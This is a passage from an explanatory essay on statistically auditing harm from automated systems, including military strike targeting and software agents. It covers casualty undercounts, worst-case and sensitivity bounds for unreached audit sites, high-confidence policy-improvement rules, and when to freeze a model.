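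Other evidence makes it unlikely that the ministry invented large numbers of deaths. When MSF (2025) surveyed the families of its staff in Gaza, most of the violent deaths it found were on the ministry's list, although medical workers' families may be better than others at getting deaths registered. According to Daily Sabah's *Study puts Gaza death toll over 75,000, challenges inflation claims*, a senior Israeli officer told reporters the ministry's figures were broadly accurate, though the army later said this did not reflect official data.

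An undercount is well supported, since a survey and a comparison of lists both found one and have mostly different weaknesses. Its size is less certain. In *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide reported deaths by a reporting rate, as in the earlier corrections, but sensibly give the rate a probability distribution instead of a single value. Violent deaths up to January 2025 totalled about 75,500 if the ministry recorded 65% of them, and about 61,400 if it recorded 80%.

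Neither figure could train a harm model directly, because the estimates include fighters as well as civilians and don't connect deaths to particular strikes. Dividing every strike's recorded deaths by 0.65 would leave strikes with no recorded deaths at zero and preserve any false comparison between open sites and buildings. Such a total is useful as a check, because a model whose predictions add up to far fewer deaths than a good survey's estimate must be missing something.

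### Cost and access in a war

Physical checks are slow but feasible. Anadolu's *Remains of 129 more Palestinians recovered from rubble in central Gaza* reports on a search of 39 destroyed buildings that ended in November 2026. Crews with one excavator, one loader and one truck needed 410 hours over 53 days. At that pace, the 50 building audits in the example would take about ten weeks. The crews recovered the remains of 129 people where 233 had been reported missing, so an excavation can still leave many deaths unconfirmed.

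Interviews are much cheaper. Ten teams of two completed the Gaza survey in a week during the war, and Spagat told DW that none of the field workers had been killed. The teams could not enter active combat zones, though, and an auditor who waits until the fighting stops will find that witnesses have moved away. A practical design would first interview displaced neighbours about every sampled strike, then excavate a random subset of the sites once the area is safe. Some sites will remain out of reach, which limits what anyone can conclude about them.

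Money probably isn't the main obstacle for a military that visited one site in 1,311 assessments. Outsiders such as Airwars have contacts and local trust but lack a complete list of strikes, while the military has the list but has a stake in the result. A credible audit needs the military's list and the outsiders' contacts and trust. The military could give the list in confidence to an independent body, which would draw the sample, and outside investigators could do the interviews without telling military units which strikes they were examining.

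### Replaying the actions of software agents

Developers of software agents have a much easier job, because they can record every command and often the complete state of the machine before it. Reviewers can then sample directly from the log, as long as the agent can't edit it. Suppose an agent has run a million commands and reviewers examine 1,000 at random. If 1% of the commands did damage, the estimate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. But if the reviewers find no damage, the upper limit on the rate of harmful commands is still about 0.3%, or 3,000 in the million.

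Saved states also let developers explore without hurting anyone. When a safety filter blocks a command that would delete some files, developers can restore a copy of the machine, run the command there and see whether anything important disappears. Lenders can't get the equivalent outcome for a rejected applicant, because nobody can rerun the past with the loan approved. Developers can choose blocked commands at random, run each one several times if the results vary, and use the outcomes to correct a filter that is too strict. They can also return to the state before a permitted command and run a milder alternative, to measure how much harm the choice caused.

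The copy has to include whatever the harm depends on. A deleted file is easy to detect on an isolated machine, but the harm from an email to a customer depends on the customer's reaction, which no saved state contains. Developers can simulate that reaction, but the results then reflect the simulator as much as the agent. For this kind of harm, they still have to contact a random sample of the people affected and ask what happened.

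## Deciding whether an uncertain estimate may change behaviour

Audits usually end with some outcomes still unknown, and somebody has to decide what the system may do. Suppose a system acts equally often in the open and against buildings. Auditors reach all the open sites and find harm at 5% of them. They reach only half of the building sites and find harm at 20% of the ones they reach. The operators have promised to keep harm below 10% of actions and want to know whether they may expand the system's use.

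If the unreached buildings resemble the reached ones, the overall harm rate is 12.5%. But auditors may have failed to reach a building because it had collapsed or because nobody survived to meet them. An analyst who can't justify a correction for this can still report a range, as the RAND study recommended for casualty counts.

### The worst-case range

The widest range needs no assumption about the missing cases. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives it by separating the cases with a known outcome from the rest:

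P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | O = 1) × P(O = 1) + P(Y = 1 | O = 0) × P(O = 0).

The audit supplies everything on the right except P(Y = 1 | O = 0), the harm rate among the unseen cases, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

P(Y = 1 | O = 1) × P(O = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | O = 1) × P(O = 1) + P(O = 0).

The width of the range is the share of cases with an unknown outcome. In the example, the harm that auditors found is 0.5 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% = 7.5% of all actions, and the buildings they did not reach account for another 25%. The overall harm rate therefore lies between 7.5% and 32.5%.

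Sampling error widens the range further. If the audit covers 100 open sites and 100 buildings, and auditors reach 50 of the buildings, it adds about 3 points at each end. With ten times as many sites, it adds only about 1 point, but the 25 points due to the unreached buildings remain.

The method also needs a limit on how bad a single outcome can be, because without one the range has no upper end. If no action can kill more than 100 people, the unreached quarter could raise the average by up to 25 deaths per action.

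Statisticians were slow to adopt these ranges. Manski writes that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a version in 1954, in a review of the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour, but that Cochran later judged the results too wide to be useful. But even a wide range can settle some questions. The harm rate for buildings lies between 10% and 60%, so buildings are at least twice as dangerous as open sites, whatever happened at the buildings the auditors didn't reach. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that worst-case ranges for the difference between two options often include zero, in which case they don't show which option is better. The range here excludes zero because the auditors reached every open site.

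A second audit team can narrow the range. Suppose it is assigned buildings from the same list by lottery, reaches only 40% of them and finds harm at 45% of those. Its range for buildings is 18% to 78%. The lottery gives both teams the same true harm rate on average, so that rate must lie in both ranges, between 18% and 60%. Although the second team's range is wider than the first's, it raises the lower end of the overall range from 7.5% to 11.5%.

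Some forms have room for only one number. The midpoint, which is 20% for the original audit, has the smallest possible worst-case error. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) studies predictions of this kind. But a reader who sees only "20%" will think it was measured.

### Limiting how different the unseen cases can be

Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by limiting how much the unseen cases may differ from the seen ones. A common measure is the odds of harm, which is the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. At the reached buildings, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Suppose the odds at the unreached buildings differ from this by at most a factor of two, so they lie between 0.125 and 0.5. These odds correspond to harm rates of 11.1% and 33.3%, and the overall harm rate lies between

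- 7.5% + 0.25 × 11.1% = 10.3%, and
- 7.5% + 0.25 × 33.3% = 15.8%.

Other factors give other ranges:

| Largest factor between the odds | Harm rate at unreached buildings | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 20% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 11.1% to 33.3% | 10.3% to 15.8% |
| 3 | 7.7% to 42.9% | 9.4% to 18.2% |
| 10 | 2.4% to 71.4% | 8.1% to 25.4% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 7.5% to 32.5% |

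The top row applies if the outcomes are missing at random within each setting, and the bottom row gives the worst-case range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) treats these two extremes as special cases of one model for selective labels and illustrates the model with consumer loans.

The factor of two is a judgement, and the audited sites can't confirm it. Manski calls the general problem the "Law of Decreasing Credibility": stronger assumptions give narrower conclusions that deserve less belief.

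Analysts also need to say what the factor applies to. In Tan's widely used 2006 model, it limits how much the odds of observing a case can change once its outcome is taken into account (*A General Approach to Relaxing Unconfoundedness*, 2025). By Bayes' rule, this amounts to limiting the ratio of each outcome's probability in unseen cases to its probability in seen cases (*Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects*, 2026). With a factor of two, Tan's model allows harm rates from 10% to 40% at the unreached buildings, so the overall rate ranges from 10% to 17.5%.

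People can better judge whether a factor is plausible when it is translated into something they have experience of. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026) describes missing yes-or-no outcomes through the odds that a case goes missing. If the odds of harm are twice as high among missing cases as among observed ones, then the odds of going missing are also twice as high for harmful cases as for harmless ones. At the upper end of the 10.3% to 15.8% range, this means auditors reach 37.5% of the harmful buildings and 54.5% of the harmless ones. Someone who has worked in a bombed city can judge whether that gap is too small. In the earlier example of jets that lost footage of 75% of harmful strikes and 50% of harmless ones, the factor was three.

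*Sensitivity analysis for nonignorable missing values in blended analysis framework* (2025) recommends a similar check in a study of weight-loss surgery. Raising one parameter from −6 to 6 increases the average body mass index of patients with no recorded value from about 40 to about 52, and doctors can judge which of these averages are realistic.

Several kinds of evidence could support or undermine a factor of two:

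- The reason for each failed visit. A road closed for unrelated repairs supports a factor near one, while a collapsed building suggests a much larger one.
- The effort each visit took. If auditors find harm at 15% of the buildings they reach on the first attempt and 30% of those that take three attempts, the odds have already risen by a factor of 2.4, and the buildings they never reach may be worse still.
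- Outside reports. If neighbours allege harm at 10% of the reached buildings and 30% of the unreached ones, a factor of two is probably too small.
- A follow-up of unreached buildings chosen at random. This is the best evidence because it measures the difference directly.

### Applying a 10% limit

Neither range justifies expanding use. The worst-case range runs from 7.5% to 32.5%, so the harm rate may be far above the limit. The factor-of-two range lies entirely above 10%, which is a reason to cut back current use as well.

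An operator who wants to expand would have to argue that the harm rate at the unreached buildings is below 10%, so the odds of harm there would be less than 4/9 of the odds at the reached ones. Reporting this break-even value shows everyone what the operator has to believe. After an air strike, the buildings that auditors couldn't reach seem unlikely to be that much safer than the others.

The operator can also use the ranges to limit the share of actions against buildings. Under the factor-of-two assumption, the overall harm rate stays within 10% if that share is at most 23%. Without any assumption about the unreached buildings, the maximum share is 9%. Both limits depend on the system not keeping the riskiest buildings when it drops the others. Safe settings can keep the overall harm rate within its limit even when another setting is dangerous, so operators should also set a limit for each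 setting.

Sampling error matters even for the open sites. If auditors find 5 harmful actions in 100, the upper 95% confidence limit is 10.2%, which narrowly fails. If they find 10 in 200, the limit is 8.3%, which passes.

### Demanding high confidence

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns this kind of test into a rule for changing a policy. The user chooses a minimum performance and an acceptable error rate δ. The probability that the procedure returns a policy that performs below the minimum is then at most δ.

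1. Put a fifth of the past records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose one candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to calculate a lower limit on the candidate's performance, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Adopt the candidate if this limit reaches the minimum. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The rule assumes that the future resembles the past, that rewards lie within known limits, and that developers know how likely the old policies were to choose each action. It also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct.

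In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, the most cautious version of the method needed 900 recorded attempts before it could improve the policy. Versions that made additional, slightly false statistical assumptions needed fewer, and even these wrongly approved a policy in less than 0.6% of cases, compared with the permitted 5%.

The weighted estimate gives untried actions a value of zero, which makes the rule more cautious if the reward measures benefit but makes those actions look safe if the reward measures harm. Developers of a harm model can avoid this problem by scoring 1 for an action with a confirmed harmless outcome and 0 for everything else, so that untried actions and unchecked outcomes count against the policy. In the audit example, confirmed harmless outcomes make up 0.5 × 95% + 0.25 × 80% = 67.5% of actions, so harm is at most 32.5%, the upper end of the worst-case range.

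A later version separates the harm limit from the goal that the system pursues. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, require that

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the learning algorithm returns, and g measures unwanted behaviour. For the 10% limit, g would be the policy's harm rate minus 10%. They tested the idea on insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. An ordinary algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, although its objective penalized low blood sugar. The constrained algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

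Other rules compare a new policy with the current one. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), developers adopt a new policy only if a lower confidence limit on its improvement is above zero. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a similar test for driving software. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses one for language models that generate several answers and return the best, and it falls back to a single answer if no larger number passes the test. These tests limit harm only relative to the current policy. If the current harm rate is 15%, a new policy with a rate of 14% can pass even though it exceeds a 10% limit.

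### Being pessimistic about thin evidence

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on old records without trying anything new. Yin and colleagues explain that choosing the policy with the best estimate can favour actions with little data and lucky results. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means comparing the unfavourable ends of the confidence intervals instead. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) examines this approach.

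Suppose action A caused harm in 10 of 200 trials, and action B caused none in 10 trials. The best estimates of their harm rates are 5% and 0%, so an ordinary learner chooses B. The upper 95% confidence limits are 8.3% and 26%, so a pessimistic learner, which compares these limits instead, chooses A. Unlike a rule that rejects any action above a fixed level of harm, a pessimistic learner always chooses something, even if every option is dangerous.

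Pessimism works only if the confidence intervals cover the real uncertainty. In the example of the thousand actions, the database shows 20 harms in 500 actions against buildings, with an upper limit of 5.8%. A pessimistic learner would choose these over an audited action with 10 harms in 200, although the true harm rate for actions against buildings is 20%. The upper limit accounts for the small sample but not for the fact that most of the harm is missing from the database. Developers could account for missing harm by using the upper end of the worst-case or sensitivity range. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) takes a related approach to unrecorded influences on past decisions. It builds a set of explanations that fit the data, then chooses the policy with the best worst case across the set.

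### Allowing for several hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar caution to whole theories of how the world works. It supposes that one of several theories is correct, but we don't know which. Averaging their predictions can understate the harm that the correct theory predicts, whereas using the highest prediction can't. Some theories are much less plausible than others, so the paper's rule takes the highest prediction only from those that fit the evidence reasonably well.

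The first version of their rule applies when the records are independent draws from one fixed process. It selects the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. With enough data, that theory's prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm. But nobody knows in advance how much data is enough, and a system that changes its own behaviour doesn't produce independent draws from one fixed process.

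The second version allows for changing data. Rank the theories by their posterior probability, and keep each one whose probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept,

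at every point in time. The rule assumes that the true theory is on the list, that the prior gives it some weight, and that developers can calculate the probabilities. For a large model, that calculation remains an open problem.

Suppose developers have three theories about the unreached buildings:

| Harm rate at unreached buildings | Probability of the theory | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|
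| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 40% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 10% | 22.5% |

The average prediction is 12.3%. The rule drops the third theory when α is 20%, which gives an upper limit of 12.5%, but keeps it when α is 5%, which raises the limit to 22.5%. If the third theory is true, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.5%. More audits of the same kind wouldn't change the theories' probabilities, because all three predict the same findings at the sites auditors can reach.

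The guarantee also depends on reliable records. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about harm that occurs with a theory about harm that somebody records. The two are equally plausible while the recording works, but if it fails, the data will tend to favour the second. Suppose 2 of 50 actions against buildings have recorded harm. A theory with a 20% harm rate and complete records is then about 250 times less likely to produce these data than one with a 4% rate. The more cautious theory would therefore be rejected even if the true rate were 20% and most harm went unrecorded. To avoid this, developers should include theories about incomplete recording. For example, the theory that 20% of actions cause harm and a fifth of that harm is recorded fits the data exactly as well as the 4% theory.

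### Updating and freezing the model

When retraining a model, developers should record the outcomes of unchecked cases as missing, even if their software requires a number in every row. If they fill the gaps with predictions, they should label them as such so that nobody later mistakes them for outcomes.

Developers should also hold back a random sample of audited cases and never use it for training or for choosing between models. A test set becomes less reliable with reuse, because developers learn something from each failed test about what would pass. For a harm model, fresh audits are worth the cost, at least before any change that exposes more people to risk. Thomas and colleagues suggest reusing old test data in practice, since the bias is small and the extra data make the test less conservative.

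The chance of ever approving a bad policy also grows with repeated updates. The 2015 paper gave a limit of 2δ on this chance, however many updates there were. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the limit to kδ for k updates, up to a maximum of 1. With δ at 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and so guarantees nothing. A team that updates its model weekly and wants a 5% limit for the whole year needs a δ of about 0.1% for each update.

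Lowering a harm estimate should require stronger evidence than raising it, because a low estimate leads to more actions and often to fewer checks. Suppose the current estimate for buildings is 20%. If 30 new audits find harm in 9 cases (30%), developers could raise the estimate at once. If they find harm in 3 cases (10%), the upper 95% confidence limit is 24%, which is above the current estimate, so developers would keep it at 20%. If 100 audits find harm in 10 cases, the upper limit is 16%, and developers could lower the estimate to 16%.

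This asymmetry can push estimates steadily upwards. If the true rate is 20% and developers audit ten batches of 30 cases, the worst batch will have a rate of about 31% on average. Developers should therefore pool the batches before each decision and store an ordinary unbiased estimate alongside the cautious one. They can then use the cautious estimate to decide what the system may do, and compare it with the unbiased one to see what they lose by being cautious.

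None of these rules covers what to do when audits stop. After that, every new action has an unknown outcome, so its worst-case harm rate runs from 0% to 100%. Earlier audits are still informative if nothing has changed, but that becomes harder to believe over time. Developers should stop retraining the model and stop expanding its use. If the current policy hasn't met the harm limit, they should return to the last one that did. In the example, this might be a policy that acts only in the open.

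Operators need to set the trigger for a freeze in advance, such as completing fewer than 80% of the planned audits in a quarter, because they will be reluctant to set one when it would immediately stop their own work. Credible outside reports should still be able to raise an estimate during the freeze, and permission to use the frozen model should expire after a fixed time. If a harm model had relied on the US military's casualty reviews, the loss of staff in early 2025 would have been a good reason to freeze it.

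### The victims of caution

All these rules make it harder to act, but not acting can also hurt people. A sniper nobody stops may shoot a family, and a patient who doesn't receive a drug may die of the disease. If the database contains only the results of actions, it omits these deaths, so a strict limit seems harmless.

Manski makes a similar complaint about medical trials. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, but a 10% to 20% chance of missing one that is better. This difference has no basis in statistical theory, and the convention doesn't account for how much patients lose from each error. Very cautious rules can also make a system useless. In a simulated game in which some choices cause an explosion, Bengio and colleagues found that their rule with a small α rejected almost every action. Few players died, but they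 earned little, and the researchers list excessive caution as an open problem.

The best reply is to treat holding off as an action with its own harm. Auditors can add rejected strike proposals to their list and follow up on a random sample of them. They can then learn whether the sniper went on to kill anyone, though not what a strike would have done. Until auditors have done this, operators shouldn't assume that inaction is either harmless or disastrous, especially if they gain from permission to act.

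Suppose such an audit shows that holding off from a building leads to harm in 20% of cases. A fixed 10% limit would then be a mistake, since it could forbid an action that harms people less often than holding off does. Manski favours minimax regret. An option's regret is the extra harm it causes compared with the best available option, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

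| Range for harm from acting against buildings | Largest regret from acting | Largest regret from holding off |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case: 10% to 60% | 40 points | 10 points |
| Factor of two: 15.6% to 26.7% | 6.7 points | 4.4 points |

Holding off is the better choice in both rows, but by much less in the second. If the planner may split the cases, the minimax-regret choice is to act in 20% of them under the worst-case range and 40% under the narrower one, which limits the damage from either mistake. *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data* (Stoye, 2007) also finds that the best rule involves randomizing. Randomizing is easier to defend for two medical treatments than for air strikes, where a planner would have to explain to survivors that their building was chosen by lottery. The table also counts every harmful case equally, so a planner would need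 to replace the percentages with expected deaths if one option kills more people at a time.

The cautious choice isn't always obvious. During the Vietnam War, the US military gave each region a security score from 1 to 5, and air commanders gave the regions with the lowest scores the highest priority for strikes. A low score may have seemed prudent, but it made bombing more likely, and earlier research had found that the bombing was largely counterproductive and increased insurgent activity. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, used data from 1969 and 1970 to look for a better score, while limiting the probability that groups of similar regions would do worse than under the old one. They concluded that the old score rated regions as too insecure and relied too heavily on military factors.

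Jia and colleagues' safety limit also takes the old score as its starting point. A stricter limit keeps more of that score, including the parts that led to bombing. The new score is only a suggestion, because the old one followed fixed rules and they had to extrapolate to decisions nobody had made. Some of their outcome data also came from the scoring system itself and from military records.

Better evidence can shorten the period in which people are worse off because of caution. In the audit example, reaching 90% of the buildings instead of half would narrow the worst-case range from 25 percentage points to 5. If auditors still found harm at 20% of the buildings they reached, the overall harm rate would lie between 11.5% and 16.5%, above the limit whatever happened in the remaining buildings. If they found harm at only 5%, the range would be 4.8% to 9.8%, and the operators could expand.
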